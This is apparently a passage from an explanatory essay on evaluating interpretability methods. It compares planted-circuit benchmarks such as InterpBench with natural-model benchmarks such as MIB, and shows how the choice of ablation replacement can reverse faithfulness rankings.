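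Furman agreed that this was a valuable direction but saw a dilemma. Researchers who train a model in a realistic way don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected, while those who force it to learn a particular algorithm have to worry about whether the training and the algorithm are realistic. Furman concluded that researchers can't trust such benchmarks enough to simply chase a higher score.

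Researchers could make training more realistic by, for example, comparing gradients in planted and ordinary models of the same task and stopping before the gradients become unusually small. Gupta and colleagues suggest putting many circuits into each model and specifying them in finer detail than whole heads. Changes like these could make both passing and failing more informative, because fewer good methods would fail and fewer bad ones would pass.

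Making the algorithm realistic is harder, because a designer has to know which algorithms natural models use. A designer could plant mechanisms that researchers have already found in language models, such as addition with numbers represented as positions on dials. But researchers found these mechanisms with existing methods, so a suite built from them would favour what those methods can already detect, and would not test whether a new method can find anything else.

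### The case for natural models

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues take the other option in Furman's dilemma, giving up a complete answer key to study natural models. They measure how a model's behaviour changes when its components receive activations from a second input. They specify this input for each example because it partly defines the task. In a sentence about Mary and John, for instance, replacing one name with a random name tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random one, rather than whether it can choose between Mary and John.

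Researchers can also use natural models to test methods that they can't test on small planted ones. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues found that the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons for locating the variables in the benchmark's tasks. A supervised method, which learns from examples where a variable is, did best. This result is a more relevant criticism of sparse autoencoders than a failure on InterpBench would have been, although it covers only the variables the researchers chose to look for.

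The designers of a planted circuit have already settled which components belong to it, but when the correct circuit isn't known, researchers have to decide what a good circuit should do. For example, some components lower the score of the right answer. A method should leave them out if the aim is to find what helps the model succeed, but include them if the aim is to explain everything the model does. MIB therefore has two scores, one for each aim.

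Scores on natural models also depend on what replaces the activations outside a circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents tools for finding and testing circuits, warns that changing this choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Geng and colleagues show experimentally that no simple rule covers the problem. Besides comparing altered circuits with each other, they compared the published circuits with the altered ones and counted how often the worse circuit received the higher faithfulness score.

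| Replacement outside the circuit | Completing a name | Completing a later year |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Average activations | 33.9% | 1.7% |
| Zeros | 3.9% | 55.6% |

Replacing activations with their averages was misleading on the names task, and replacing them with zeros was misleading on the years task. Using activations from other prompts looks safest, but the test used to decide which circuit was worse also used them, which favours this kind of replacement. A good faithfulness score on a natural model therefore supports only the conclusion that the method found a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour on that task, with that kind of replacement.

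Planted models can help to check faithfulness measures. On an InterpBench task that swaps neighbouring elements, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with altered versions of it. When ablated activations were replaced with zeros, the worse circuit got the higher faithfulness score in 71.7% of these pairs, and the higher-scoring circuit matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. This refutes the claim that a higher faithfulness score always identifies a better circuit, whether or not the planted circuit resembles anything in a language model.
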